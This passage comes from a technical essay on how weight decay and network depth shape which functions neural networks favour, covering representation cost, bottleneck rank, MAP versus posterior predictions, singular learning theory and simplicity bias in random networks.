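The case of a single direction explains the exponent 2/L. The L2 penalty for stretching by s in L steps is smallest when each step stretches by s^(1/L), again by the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means. Each step then adds s^(2/L) to the penalty.

The next table gives the cost per layer, R/L, for three matrices with two singular values each.

| Layers L | Singular values (1, 1) | Singular values (√2, 0) | Singular values (3, 0) |
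|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.41 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.19 | 1.73 |
| Limit of infinite depth | 2 | 1 | 1 |

A single layer is ordinary ridge regression, which gives matrices with singular values (1, 1) and (√2, 0) the same penalty because their squares have the same sum. With two layers, the penalty per layer is the sum of the singular values (the nuclear norm), which is smaller for the rank-1 matrix. As the number of layers grows, the penalty per layer approaches the rank. At moderate depth, it depends on both the rank and the size of the singular values. The matrix in the last column has rank 1, but with two layers its penalty is still larger than that of the full-rank matrix in the first column. It becomes smaller only at four layers.

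Simple here means low rank, which has nothing to do with bending, since all of these functions are linear. The result again describes the global minimum. A later section covers whether trained networks end up with low rank.

### Deep ReLU networks

Nobody has found an explicit formula for R in ReLU networks with three or more layers, but Ongie and Parhi were able to describe its geometry, with biases unpenalised. Multiplying the weights of every layer by |α|^(1/L), with suitable changes to the biases and signs, multiplies the output by α. So

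R(αf) = |α|^(2/L) R(f)

Multiplying a function's outputs by ten multiplies its L2 penalty by 10 in a network with two layers, by 3.2 with four and by 1.6 with ten. As networks get deeper, the penalty depends less on the size of a function's outputs and more on the function's structure.

With more than two layers, the cost also stops being convex. In a two-layer network, the average of two functions never costs more than the average of their costs, but in deeper networks it can, even in linear ones. Suppose one matrix keeps only the first coordinate of its input and another keeps only the second. Each costs 1 per layer at any depth. Their average has singular values (½, ½) and costs 1 per layer with two layers, 1.41 with four and 2 in the limit of infinite depth. Ongie and Parhi proved the corresponding result for ReLU networks with more than two layers and at least two inputs and two outputs,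 where the functions below a given cost do not form a convex set. Raising R/L to the power L/2 gives a quasi-norm, which scales like a norm (a measure of length) but satisfies the triangle inequality only up to a constant factor.

A small L2 penalty limits how steep a network's function can be, but this limit loosens quickly with depth. If the squared weights sum to R across L layers, the slope can be at most (R/L)^(L/2), which grows exponentially with L when R/L is fixed above 1. When R/L is 2, for example, the bound is 2 for a two-layer network and 1,024 for a twenty-layer network. The view of weight decay as a smoothness penalty therefore doesn't carry over directly to deep networks.

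A deep network with small weights can compute an extremely jagged function. A standard example uses the function t(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − ½), which rises from 0 to 1 at x = ½ and returns to 0 at x = 1. Applying t ten times produces a sawtooth with 512 teeth of height 1 between 0 and 1. A network with ten hidden layers of two units each can compute this sawtooth with squared weights that add up to 382. By the formula of Savarese and colleagues, a two-layer network needs squared weights that add up to about 4.2 million to compute the same function.

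Nakhleh and Nowak (2026), in *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, trace this effect to scale compounding across layers. Doubling all the weights in a bias-free L-layer network multiplies its output by 2ᴸ but its squared norm by only 4. They study the path norm, which accounts for this compounding by multiplying the absolute weights along each path from input to output and summing the products. Under this measure, depth barely matters for ReLU functions of one input, because it enlarges the set of functions available at a given norm by at most a fixed factor. But weight decay penalises the squared weights, not the path norm, so the sawtooth still incurs only a small penalty.

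Training may not choose a sawtooth, however. When Savarese and colleagues trained networks with two, three and four hidden layers on their ten points, the learned functions still minimised the two-layer cost. They call this result, from one small dataset, anecdotal.

Depth can also determine which functions a network can learn. In *Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Parkinson, Ongie and colleagues (2024) compared a two-layer and a three-layer learner that both look for a good fit with small weights. They constructed a family of functions for which the number of examples needed grows polynomially with the number of inputs for the three-layer learner, but exponentially for the two-layer learner. A two-layer network needs very large weights to compute the true function, and another function that needs much smaller weights fits the same examples. The two-layer learner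 therefore picks that wrong function until there are enough examples to rule it out. The three-layer learner can learn from polynomially many examples anything that the two-layer learner can. A preference for small weights helps only if the architecture in use can compute the true function with small weights.

### Bottleneck rank

The low-rank result has a nonlinear version for very deep ReLU networks. The bottleneck rank of f is the smallest number k such that the input can be reduced to k numbers and the output computed from those alone. If fifty outputs depend only on the average of a hundred inputs, the bottleneck rank is 1, however complicated the dependence is.

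Depth favours a low bottleneck rank because each extra layer adds roughly k to the penalty. A deep network can compute the k numbers in its first few layers and the output in its last few. Each layer in between only has to pass the k numbers along, which takes k weights of size 1. The total penalty is roughly kL, plus the penalty on the layers at the two ends.

Jacot (2023), in *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features*, makes this precise by expanding the cost at large depth:

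R(f) ≈ L R₀(f) + R₁(f)

Jacot conjectures that R₀ always equals the bottleneck rank. Earlier work by Jacot proved that R₀ lies between the Jacobian rank and the bottleneck rank. The Jacobian rank is the largest number of independent directions in which the output can move near any one input. The two ranks often agree, but they differ for the function that returns every point on the outline of a square unchanged. Near most points the output can move only along the edge, so the Jacobian rank is 1. The bottleneck rank is 2, because no continuous map can lay a closed loop along a line without overlaps.

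The second term, R₁, measures how irregular the function is. For a linear network it is 2 log(s₁s₂…), where the product runs over the non-zero singular values, and Jacot proves a similar lower bound for nonlinear functions. Stretching one direction by a factor of 1,000 adds 13.8 to R₁, whatever the depth, while carrying one more dimension through fifty layers adds about 50 to the first term. In very deep networks, the penalty therefore favours functions with few internal dimensions, even if they have some very steep slopes.

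Taken to its limit, this preference becomes harmful. Any finite training set can be fitted exactly with bottleneck rank 1, by placing the inputs at different points on a line and then drawing a curve through all the outputs in turn. If the outputs fill k dimensions, the curve has to be very irregular, and R₁ grows like 2(1 − 1/k) log n for n examples. With k = 2 and 60,000 examples, that is only about 11, less than the reduction of about 50 that a fifty-layer network gets by dropping a dimension. This estimate ignores constants, but Jacot's earlier work proved that such fits exist as local minima at large enough depth. Jacot reports never having seen training reach one, possibly because the fits are so irregular or because the minima are very narrow.

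Jacot's experiments agree with the expansion. On synthetic data of rank 2, the squared norm after training grew with depth along nearly straight lines, and the slope of each line matched the rank of the middle layers. Beyond 25 layers, training failed and every weight went to zero.

### Residual networks

The argument for bottleneck rank relies on the L2 penalty on the weights that pass numbers from layer to layer. Residual networks (ResNets), a family that includes today's large language models, avoid this penalty. Each block of layers adds its result to its input, so a block with all its weights at zero passes its input on unchanged.

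Boix-Adsera (2025), in *On the inductive bias of infinite-depth ResNets and the bottleneck rank*, shows that a preference for low rank survives anyway, thanks to the matrices at the two ends of the network that map the input in and the output out. For infinitely deep linear ResNets with two weight matrices per block, half the squared norm comes to a sum over the singular values s of A. Under ordinary weight decay, which penalises all the weights equally, each s contributes

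s if s ≤ 1, and 1 + log s if s > 1

The matrices in the earlier table then have L2 penalties of 2, 1.35 and 2.10. A two-layer linear network gives 2, 1.41 and 3 on the same scale, so even with infinite depth, a ResNet's penalty moves only part of the way from the nuclear norm to the rank. The penalty approaches the rank only when the blocks are penalised much less than the end matrices. Boix-Adsera's result on bottleneck rank for ReLU ResNets also requires this imbalance.

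### Enough width and a global minimum

Every minimisation over functions in this section assumes unlimited width. This is a mild assumption for two layers, but the known guarantees for deeper networks require enormous layers. Ongie and Parhi show that n² units in each hidden layer are enough for n training examples, which comes to 3.6 billion units per layer for 60,000 images. Jacot, Hongler and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Learning in L2-regularized DNNs*, had already proved that widening the layers beyond n(n + 1) units can't lower the minimum. They also gave an example with a local minimum that needs n²/4 units, so the required width does grow quadratically in the worst case, though far fewer units were enough on ordinary image data.

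If the width is fixed and smaller, there may not be a perfect fit with the smallest norm. Theorists often describe very weak weight decay as selecting the smallest-norm solution among all the best fits. Martinet and Bungert (2026), in *On the (non-)closedness of the set of ReLU networks*, proved a version of this for networks with one hidden layer of fixed width. They also constructed a function that networks with hidden layers of four and six units can approximate arbitrarily closely, in both its values and its slopes, but cannot compute exactly. If the loss measures the error in both, it can get arbitrarily close to zero but never reach it, and the weights grow without limit as it approaches zero. No best fit exists in this case, so there is no smallest-norm one for weak decay to select.

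The other assumption is that training finds the global minimum of loss plus penalty. Gradient descent is not guaranteed to do this for these networks, so Boix-Adsera says the representation cost only approximates which functions training favours.

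## Why the most probable weights do not give the most probable function

The weights that minimise the loss plus the L2 penalty are the most probable (MAP) weights, but they don't usually compute the most probable function. Given a weight prior and some data, one can predict with the MAP weights, with the function whose own posterior density is highest, or with the posterior average obtained by marginalisation. These predictions can differ even in a network with two weights.

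### One observation, three predictions

Take the earlier example of a single output f = w₁w₂ with standard Gaussian weights, and suppose we observe y, which is f plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. Up to a constant, the negative logarithm of the posterior over weights is

(y − f)²/2 + (w₁² + w₂²)/2

For a given f, the weights with the lowest penalty both have size √|f|, and that penalty is |f|. The MAP weights therefore give the f that minimises (y − f)²/2 + |f|. This is f = y − 1 if y is above 1, and f = 0 if y is between −1 and 1. For y = 2, the MAP weights are (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and both give f = 1.

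The prior density of f is K₀(|f|)/π, where K₀ is a modified Bessel function that also appears in *Minimaxity and Admissibility of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) for products of two Gaussian variables. K₀(|f|) grows like −log|f| near zero, so the prior density is infinite at f = 0. The likelihood is positive there, so the posterior density is also infinite at f = 0, and for y = 2 it has no other peak.

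To compute the average, we first hold w₁ fixed. Then f is Gaussian with variance w₁², and its expected value given y is y w₁²/(1 + w₁²). Averaging this numerically over the posterior for w₁ gives 0.83.

| Method | Prediction for y = 2 |
|---|---|
| MAP weights | 1 |
| Highest posterior density of f | 0 |
| Posterior average | 0.83 |

The zero in the second row is a poor prediction, because the posterior probability that f lies within 0.01 of zero is only 2.3%. If we raise y to 10, the MAP weights give 9 and the average is 8.9. The density is still infinite at zero, even though the probability that f lies within 0.01 of zero is now below one in a billion billion.

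### Changing the parameters

The MAP prediction has a different weakness, which is that it depends on how one writes the weights down. Suppose the model is simply f = w, with a standard Gaussian prior, noise variance 1 and an observation y = 2. The posterior is a Gaussian centred on 1, so the MAP estimate and the average are both 1. Now describe the same model with the parameter u = 1/w. The density of u contains an extra factor w² from the change of variables, so the MAP estimate maximises

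−(2 − w)²/2 − w²/2 + 2 log|w|

The maximum is at w = 1.62. Neither the data nor the probability of any set of functions has changed, and the average is still 1.

Qiu and colleagues ran this experiment with a linear model built from bell-shaped curves. With the usual weights, the MAP estimate had many small coefficients and a smooth fit. With inverted weights, it used more of the curves and the fit was less smooth. They also give a more extreme example, which uses the parameter u = (w − a)³. The density of u is infinite at w = a, so the MAP estimate is w = a whatever the data are, and a can be any number.

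The same belief about weights leads to different MAP functions in different coordinates, which weakens the reading of weight decay as a belief about functions. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (2023) shows that the peaks of the density stay where they were if one changes the measure of volume along with the parameters. This makes the MAP function consistent across coordinates, but someone must first choose which coordinates define volume. Qiu and colleagues doubt that the problem matters much in practice, since engineers do not switch parametrizations as they work and have developed their methods around the standard ones.

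### Wolpert's correction

Wolpert's aim was to find the function with the highest posterior density. When there are as many weights as output values, that density is the weight density divided by |det J(w)|, the Jacobian factor. Taking negative logarithms turns the division into an extra term in the training objective:

loss + λ‖w‖² + log|det J(w)|

The loss here is the negative log-likelihood summed over the examples.

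For outputs of the form tanh(w), the extra term is −2 log cosh(w) per weight, which pushes weights away from zero. Wolpert shows that without weight decay, and with only one example per weight, this push can leave the objective with no minimum. Adding weight decay restores a minimum. With λ = 0.2 and no data, the ordinary penalty is lowest at w = 0, while the corrected penalty is lowest at about w = ±5, where the output is almost exactly ±1.

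In networks with hidden units, the correction looks more like a preference for simplicity. The determinant is small wherever large changes to the weights barely change the function. Such weights need little precision, so a short message can describe them, and Wolpert calls the correction an automatic form of minimum description length. The determinant is zero when a hidden unit's outgoing weight is zero or when two hidden units are identical. Wolpert took this as an argument for pruning (removing units) and for forcing units to share weights, which are established ways of simplifying a network. In some architectures, the same argument supports ignoring an input.

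This argument is too strong, however, because the density at these points is infinite and no finite amount of data can outweigh it. To avoid this, Wolpert chose a weight prior that falls to zero there, but slowly enough to leave some preference for nearby weights. A Gaussian prior falls to zero only as weights go to infinity, so it is positive at a pruned network. The extra preference for pruning therefore depends on a specially designed prior, which ordinary weight decay does not provide.

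The correction doesn't depend on the data, so it can be absorbed into the prior. If we multiply the weight prior by |det J(w)|, the factor cancels the correction, and ordinary training finds the function of highest density under the new prior. But changing the prior also changes the average prediction. Suppose f = tanh(w), with a standard Gaussian prior on w, and we observe a value of 1 with noise variance 1. The average prediction is 0.32 under the original prior and 0.20 under the modified one. So we can't justify ordinary training this way and also keep the original average. MacKay's evidence method has the same conflict, because it uses an average to set the width of the prior and a peak to choose the weights.

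### Searching for the most probable function

Qiu and colleagues tested whether it helps to look for the function of highest density. With their distribution over inputs in place of Wolpert's list, the objective becomes

loss + λ‖w‖² + ½ log det E[J(x)ᵀJ(x)]

where J(x) contains the derivatives of the outputs at input x, and E averages over that distribution.

The first experiment used a model that avoids infinite densities, a sum of sines and cosines whose coefficients are tanh of the weights. The true function was drawn from the model's own prior, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 was added. The new objective gave lower error on new inputs than MAP weights did over a wide range of sample sizes. With few examples, MAP weights fitted the noise almost perfectly, while the new objective's training error stayed near 0.1, the noise level.

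The method also found flatter minima, where the loss rises slowly as the weights move away. The extra term causes this. When a model fits well, the curvature of the loss is approximately the average of JᵀJ over the training inputs, and the extra term penalises nearly the same matrix.

These conditions were favourable because the prior and the noise level were exactly right. When the researchers set the model's noise level to ten times the true value, the extra term outweighed the data and the error rose sharply, while MAP weights were much less affected. Using a distribution over inputs that covered only a tenth of the test range also made the results worse.

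Real networks have the symmetries that cause infinite densities, so the exact objective has trivial solutions that ignore the data. Qiu and colleagues removed these solutions by adding a small constant to the diagonal of the matrix. Computing the determinant requires far too much computation for a large network, so they approximated it with a penalty on how much the outputs change when small random noise is added to the weights.

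With this version, a network with three hidden layers had lower error than MAP weights on seven of eight small regression datasets. On white wine quality, for example, the error fell from 0.758 to 0.714. Image classifiers gained less. For a network pretrained on a large image collection, accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, rose from 96.3% to 96.4%, and the network's confidence matched its accuracy somewhat better. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the distinction between the most probable weights and the most probable function matters less when nobody has a well-motivated prior, as is usual in deep learning.

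The function of highest density is not always closer to the posterior average than the function given by the MAP weights. In their example with two bumps whose heights are exponentials of Gaussian weights, it was closer when the weight prior was wide, but the MAP weights gave the closer function when the prior was narrow.

### When the predictions agree

If the outputs are linear in the weights and the noise is Gaussian, as in ridge regression, all three methods give the same prediction. The Jacobian factor is constant, so it doesn't move the peak of the posterior. The posterior over weights is Gaussian, so the posterior over outputs is too, and the peak of a Gaussian is its mean. In a linear classifier the factor is still constant, so the MAP weights give the function of highest density, but the posterior is no longer Gaussian, so the average prediction can differ from the MAP prediction.

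A Gaussian process with a fixed kernel behaves like the linear model. Its posterior is Gaussian, so its most probable function is its mean, as Papagiannouli, Trevisan and Zito (2026) note in *Beyond NNGP*. The output prior of a very wide network approaches a Gaussian process, but the prediction from the MAP weights matches the other two only if training adjusts the last layer alone, which makes the network linear in its trainable weights.

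Adding units to the product example shows what happens when training adjusts both layers. Let f = u₁v₁ + … + u_N v_N, where each uⱼ has variance 1 and each vⱼ has variance 1/N, the scaling that leads to a Gaussian process. The prior variance of f is 1 at every width. By the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, the cheapest weights for f incur a penalty of √N |f|, which grows with the width. For y = 2 and noise variance 1, the predictions are:

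| Width N | MAP weights | Highest density of f | Posterior average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The density peak and the average converge, as expected for a Gaussian process, but the MAP weights are zero from width 4 onwards. A wide network has very many weight settings that give f close to 1, each with a somewhat larger norm than the zero setting. The average includes all of them, whereas the MAP estimate is chosen by comparing the densities of individual settings.

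### Zero temperature

The methods also agree when both the noise and the weight prior become very narrow together. Multiply both variances by a number T, called the temperature. The posterior over weights is then proportional to

exp(−[loss + ½‖w‖²]/T)

with the loss and penalty measured at T = 1. As T approaches zero, this distribution concentrates on the minimisers of loss plus L2 penalty, as *The twin peaks of learning neural networks* (2024) describes. If all the minimisers compute the same function, the average becomes the MAP prediction. In the original two-weight example with y = 2, the average is 0.83 at T = 1, 0.94 at T = 0.1 and 0.995 at T = 0.01.

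The output prior changes in a related way. At temperature T, the density of f = w₁w₂ is K₀(|f|/T)/(πT). For small T this is approximately

e^(−|f|/T) / √(2πT|f|)

The exponent contains half the representation cost, which is 2|f| here. The square root reflects the volume of weights that give f, and it changes far more slowly than the exponential as T falls. For a general network, if P_T is the output prior at temperature T,

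−T log P_T(outputs close to f) → ½R(f)

where T goes to zero first and the tolerance around f shrinks afterwards. Volume drops out of the limit, and what remains is the smallest weight norm. Volume can still break ties, for instance between the sharp corner and the gradual bend that had equal costs in a two-layer network. The density remains infinite at f = 0 for every positive T, but the spike contains a vanishing share of the posterior probability.

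This limit is informative for real-valued outputs but not for the prior over labels in a bias-free ReLU classifier. Scaling all the weights by the same positive factor doesn't change the labels, so weights with norm arbitrarily close to zero can produce any achievable labelling, and its probability depends only on the volume of weights that produce it.

The limit also assumes a fixed number of weights. Papagiannouli and colleagues study networks whose width N grows while the data become more precise in proportion to N. They also find that the probability of a rescaled output h falls exponentially, like exp(−N I(h)). The rate I(h) combines a norm, measured with some kernel, and a penalty for how rarely random weights produce that kernel. It is not half the representation cost per unit, because the number of weights also grows with N and volume contributes to the exponent.

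We can work this out for the sum of products. Let h be the average of N products of standard Gaussian weights. The smallest penalty that gives h is N|h|, but the rate is much lower for small outputs:

| Output h | Penalty divided by N | Rate I(h) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 10 | 8.3 |

With an observation of 2 and noise variance 1/N, the MAP weights give h = 1 at every width, while the posterior average of h approaches 1.31 as the width grows. More precise data therefore do not make the two values agree if the network grows at the same time.

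### Volume and the amount of data

In practice the usual question is what happens as the data grow while the network stays the same. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory answers it for models in which many weight settings give the same function. Its central quantity is the free energy, the negative logarithm of the evidence:

Fₙ = −log ∫ p(w) p(D|w) dw

Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, state Watanabe's theorem as follows:

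Fₙ = nLₙ(w₀) + c log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded random term

Here w₀ is a best setting of the weights, Lₙ is the average loss on the n examples, c is the learning coefficient, and m, a positive integer, is its multiplicity. Most texts write the learning coefficient as λ, but here λ is the strength of the penalty.

The learning coefficient c describes how fast the prior volume of acceptable weights shrinks as the limit on the loss gets stricter. If the loss may exceed its minimum by at most ε, this volume is roughly proportional to ε^c, apart from logarithmic factors. Making ε 100 times smaller divides the volume by about 10 if c = ½ and by about 100 if c = 1. In an ordinary model with d weights and no redundancy, c = d/2, so 2c acts as an effective number of weights.

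Suppose a network has one input x, one linear hidden unit and two outputs, w₁w₂x and w₁w₃x. If the true function is zero, any weights with w₁ = 0 compute it, whatever w₂ and w₃ are, and c = ½. If the true function is not zero, the weights that compute it form a curve, and c = 1. Three weights without redundancy would give c = 3/2.

If we apply the formula separately to the regions of weights around different functions, we find that volume favours the zero function by a factor of about √n, ignoring constants. With 100 examples, this factor is 10. If the true function is not zero, the evidence against the zero function grows in proportion to n and eventually outweighs this advantage.

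The weight prior hardly appears in the formula. A Gaussian with fixed variance is positive everywhere, so it doesn't change how fast the volume shrinks and leaves the learning coefficient c unchanged. It adds a constant, ‖w₀‖²/(2σ²), to the free energy, while the other terms grow. Changing coordinates doesn't affect c either, though it can change the MAP estimate. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) explains that the Jacobian of a smooth, invertible change of coordinates affects only a factor in the integral, not the exponent.

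For a fixed prior and a growing dataset, then, volume eventually matters more than weight norm. But engineers usually average the loss over the examples and keep λ fixed, which narrows the implied prior as the data grow. The posterior is then proportional to exp(−n[L(w) + λ‖w‖²]), which is the zero-temperature limit with T = 1/n. The penalty grows in proportion to n and the volume term only as log n, so the norm again matters more than volume. Whether norm or volume decides between two functions that fit equally well therefore depends on how λ changes as data are added.

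The theorem requires a bounded set of weights and an analytic loss. Analyticity is a strong form of smoothness that ReLU networks lack. The theorem also describes only the limit of large n, but *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) derives versions for finite datasets. According to *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, the errors of the large-n formula could be exponentially large in the number of weights for realistic networks and datasets.

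### Does degeneracy explain generalisation?

Since the posterior favours functions with a low learning coefficient, some writers have presented singular learning theory as the reason neural networks obey Occam's razor. Joar Skalse disputed this in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023). A low coefficient means that many nearby weights compute almost the same function. Whether that function is also simple depends on the parameter-function map, and the theorem applies equally to maps where functions with low coefficients are not simple.

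Skalse argued that a model of degree-four polynomials would prefer complicated polynomials to simple ones if each coefficient were a product of weights, with one weight for the constant and five for the highest power. The example doesn't quite work, because each of the five coefficients adds ½ to the learning coefficient c whether or not it is zero, so every polynomial has c = 5/2. Adding a fixed, jagged function g to the output of the three-weight network above gives an example that does work. None of the learning coefficients change, but the function with the lowest one is now g instead of zero.

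Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on the theory, replied in the discussion under *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that the learning coefficient measures how hard a function is to represent with a particular model, and was never meant to measure the function on its own. Murfet thought the theory comes close to explaining how models with more weights than examples can generalise at all, but agreed that it does not explain why neural networks in particular generalise on natural data. In Murfet's view, that problem reduces to why networks have low learning coefficients on such data, which nobody has answered.

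Patrick Foré, of the University of Amsterdam, objected to Skalse's further claim that the theory ignores the prior and the parameter-function map. He correctly replied that the coefficient depends on both, as well as on the true distribution, and that the expected error of the Bayesian average is about c/n when the model contains the truth. The difficulty remains, however, because one still has to calculate c for a given network and dataset, and for the network with g added, c is low exactly when the truth is g.

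Troiani and Murfet have since related the coefficient to program length. They construct a single program that reproduces a model's evidence to within a constant factor. It follows that the data have a code of length at most

nLₙ(w₀) + c log n − (m − 1) log log n + constant

in units of natural logarithms, where the code is based on a sum over all programs that output the data. A low learning coefficient therefore does imply a shorter bound, provided the loss is the same. But the constant includes the length of the program that describes the model. For the network with g added, that program has to describe g, so a jagged g with no short description makes the constant large. The result also gives only an upper limit on the code length, so it cannot show that functions with high coefficients are complex.

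Liam Carroll, who wrote one of the posts that Skalse criticised, expects low coefficients to go with low Kolmogorov complexity in real neural networks. Skalse agrees, but thinks the explanation has to come from the parameter-function map. On this view, if simple functions occupy far more of the weight space than complex ones, a network that fits the data is likely to be simple, and the theorem about large datasets is not needed.

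## How simple the functions of random networks are, and whether weight size matters

Researchers can estimate how much of the weight space simple functions occupy by drawing weights at random and counting how often each function appears. This doesn't work for most networks, because there are so many possible functions that no two draws would give the same one. Experiments therefore use small true-or-false functions. A function of seven binary inputs is defined by 128 true-or-false answers, one for each combination of inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, such functions.

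### Sampling seven-bit functions

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, drew 100 million random weight settings for a network with two hidden layers of 40 units, using a uniform distribution rather than a Gaussian. The network could compute almost any function. When they trained it on 1,000 randomly chosen functions, it fitted every one perfectly. If random weights had produced all functions equally often, the chance of seeing any function twice in the sample would have been below one in 10²². Instead, some functions appeared many times, and the frequent ones had low Lempel-Ziv complexity.

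The probabilities stayed below a ceiling of the form

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where K(f) is the Lempel-Ziv complexity of the row of answers, and a and b depend on the network but not on f. The fitted values were a ≈ 0.38 and b ≈ 0, so ten more units of complexity lower the ceiling by a factor of about 14.

A simple function can still have a probability far below the upper bound. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a five-input function whose outputs are 1001 repeated eight times. This string compresses very well, and the function depends only on whether the last two inputs are equal, but it never appeared in 100 million draws.

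Valle Pérez and Louis's group also trained the seven-input network on half of the 128 inputs and tested it on the rest. The network did better than a learner that picks at random among all the functions that fit the training half, unless the true function was close to the maximum complexity. The random learner is right half the time on average, because half of the functions that fit the training data output 0 on any given test input and half output 1.

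### Why the coding theorem is only suggestive

The theoretical motivation for the ceiling is the coding theorem, which bounds the probability that a universal computer outputs x when it runs random bits as a program. The probability lies between 2^(−K(x)) and 2^(−K(x) + c), where K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x and c is a constant that depends on the computer. Kamal Dingle, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis proposed a weaker version for ordinary input-output maps. The parameter-function map is such a map, with random weights in place of random programs.

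However, a neural network isn't a universal computer, and as Mingard and colleagues point out, the proof of the upper bound relies on the output probabilities being uncomputable. For a network they are computable. The constant c could also easily be larger than the differences in complexity between rows of only 128 bits. Valle Pérez and colleagues say that the bound is not fully rigorous for short strings and computable complexity measures, and they rely on its success in experiments.

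In *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) identify a more basic gap in the argument, which assumes that the map is biased. A map that gave all 2¹²⁸ functions the same probability would also satisfy an upper bound of this form, because no string of 128 bits has a Kolmogorov complexity much above 128. The coding theorem therefore suggests that a biased network should favour simple functions, but not that the network is biased.

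### What can be proved

The 2019 paper has a proof for the perceptron, a single unit with no hidden layer. Suppose a perceptron has n binary inputs and no bias, and outputs 1 if w·x is positive and 0 otherwise. Let T be the number of the 2ⁿ possible input vectors for which it outputs 1. If flipping the sign of any weight leaves the weight distribution unchanged, as with a Gaussian centred on zero, then T is equally likely to take every value from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1.

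The result can be derived by fixing the sizes of the weights and letting only their signs vary. If N is the set of negative weights, the answer to x is yes when the positive weights that x switches on have a larger total size than the negative ones it switches on. Adding the sizes of the negative weights that x leaves off to both sides of this inequality makes the right-hand side the total size of N and the left-hand side the total size of a set of weights that depends on x. As x runs through all 2ⁿ inputs, this set runs through every possible subset exactly once. So T is the number of subsets with a larger total than N, which is the rank of N. With Gaussian weights no two subsets have the same total, so each of the 2ⁿ choices of signs gives a different T, and all the choices are equally likely.

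With seven inputs, each value of T has probability 1/128. Only the function that always answers no has T = 0, so its probability is 1/128. Seven functions share T = 1, so they average 1/896 each. Far more functions share the values near T = 64, so each of those is much less likely on average. The perceptron thus favours lopsided functions, which give nearly all inputs the same answer. The paper calls these functions low entropy, and proves that adding ReLU layers strengthens the preference for them in very wide networks without biases.

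Lopsidedness is a crude kind of simplicity, and it doesn't quite account for everything in the sampling experiments. Among the perceptron's functions with T = 64, which are all balanced, the seven most frequent were the ones that copy a single input, and these are about as simple as a balanced function can be. The theorem also depends on how the inputs are coded. If the two values are −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, opposite inputs always produce opposite outputs, so a perceptron without a bias classifies exactly half of the inputs as positive and the preference for lopsided functions disappears. Adding hidden layers quickly restores it.

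Giacomo De Palma, Bobak Kiani and Seth Lloyd proved that very wide random networks are much less sensitive to changes in the input than random functions are. The kernel rule for ReLU networks shows roughly how large the effect is. In a network with seven inputs coded as −1 and 1, one very wide hidden layer and no biases, the outputs before and after flipping one input have a correlation of 0.76. Two Gaussian outputs with correlation ρ have different signs with probability arccos(ρ)/π, so the flip changes the answer 22% of the time, compared with 50% for a function chosen at random.

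### Scaling the weights of a ReLU classifier

None of these results shows that smaller weights give simpler functions. In a ReLU classifier without biases, multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves every label unchanged, so scaling the weights down can't make the labelling simpler.

Drawing weights with standard deviation σ is the same as drawing standard Gaussian weights u and multiplying them by σ. If P_σ(f) is the prior probability of the labelling f, then

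P_σ(f) = Pr[σu gives the labels f] = Pr[u gives the labels f] = P₁(f)

for every σ. The same holds if each layer has its own σ, because scaling one layer by c multiplies the outputs by c. Since λ = 1/(2σ²), making the L2 penalty stronger or weaker corresponds to exactly the same prior over labels. Mingard and colleagues note this invariance for the perceptron.

The posterior can still depend on σ, because the likelihood depends on the size of the outputs as well as their order. If σ is tiny, the outputs are all close to zero and the network gives every class nearly the same probability, so the data hardly affect the posterior. If σ is huge, the network gives one class nearly all the probability, so the likelihood practically rules out any weights that get a training label wrong. In this kind of network, σ changes how strongly the data affect the posterior but doesn't change the prior probability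 of each labelling.

With biases the invariance is no longer exact, but it seems to hold well enough in practice. Mingard, Rees and colleagues report that in ReLU networks with small biases, the distribution over seven-bit functions barely changed with the spread of the weights (*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, the 2025 *Nature Communications* version of the 2023 paper).

### Order and chaos in tanh networks

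The same paper also examines tanh networks, where the spread of the weights does matter. Increasing the spread moves these networks from the ordered phase into the chaotic one, where similar inputs drift apart from layer to layer. With infinite width, infinite depth and very large weights, the outputs at different inputs become independent, so every function has the same probability, 2⁻¹²⁸, and simple functions are no longer favoured.

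Mingard and colleagues used networks with ten layers of width 40 and drew 100 million weight settings for each value of σ_w they tested, from 1 to 8. At σ_w = 1 the prior was almost the same as for ReLU networks, and the preference for simple functions weakened steadily as σ_w increased. They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs, from 1,000 random starting points for each target function, until the networks made no training errors. On simple targets, networks that started with σ_w = 8 made clearly more errors on the other 64 inputs than those that started with σ_w = 1, but on very complex targets both did badly.

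With σ_w = 1, the function that training found most often was usually simpler than the target, while with σ_w = 8 the learned functions were usually more complex. In a further test with 100 training inputs and 10,000 trained networks, no network with σ_w = 8 learned a function with a complexity below about 70, and none with σ_w = 1 learned one above that.

What makes this surprising is that the prior at σ_w = 8 still favours simple functions enormously. By the authors' estimate, the simplest functions are about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. This isn't enough, because complex functions are so numerous. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ. If each has probability 2^(−aK), the total probability of all the functions with complexity K is proportional to

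2ᴷ × 2^(−aK) = 2^((1−a)K)

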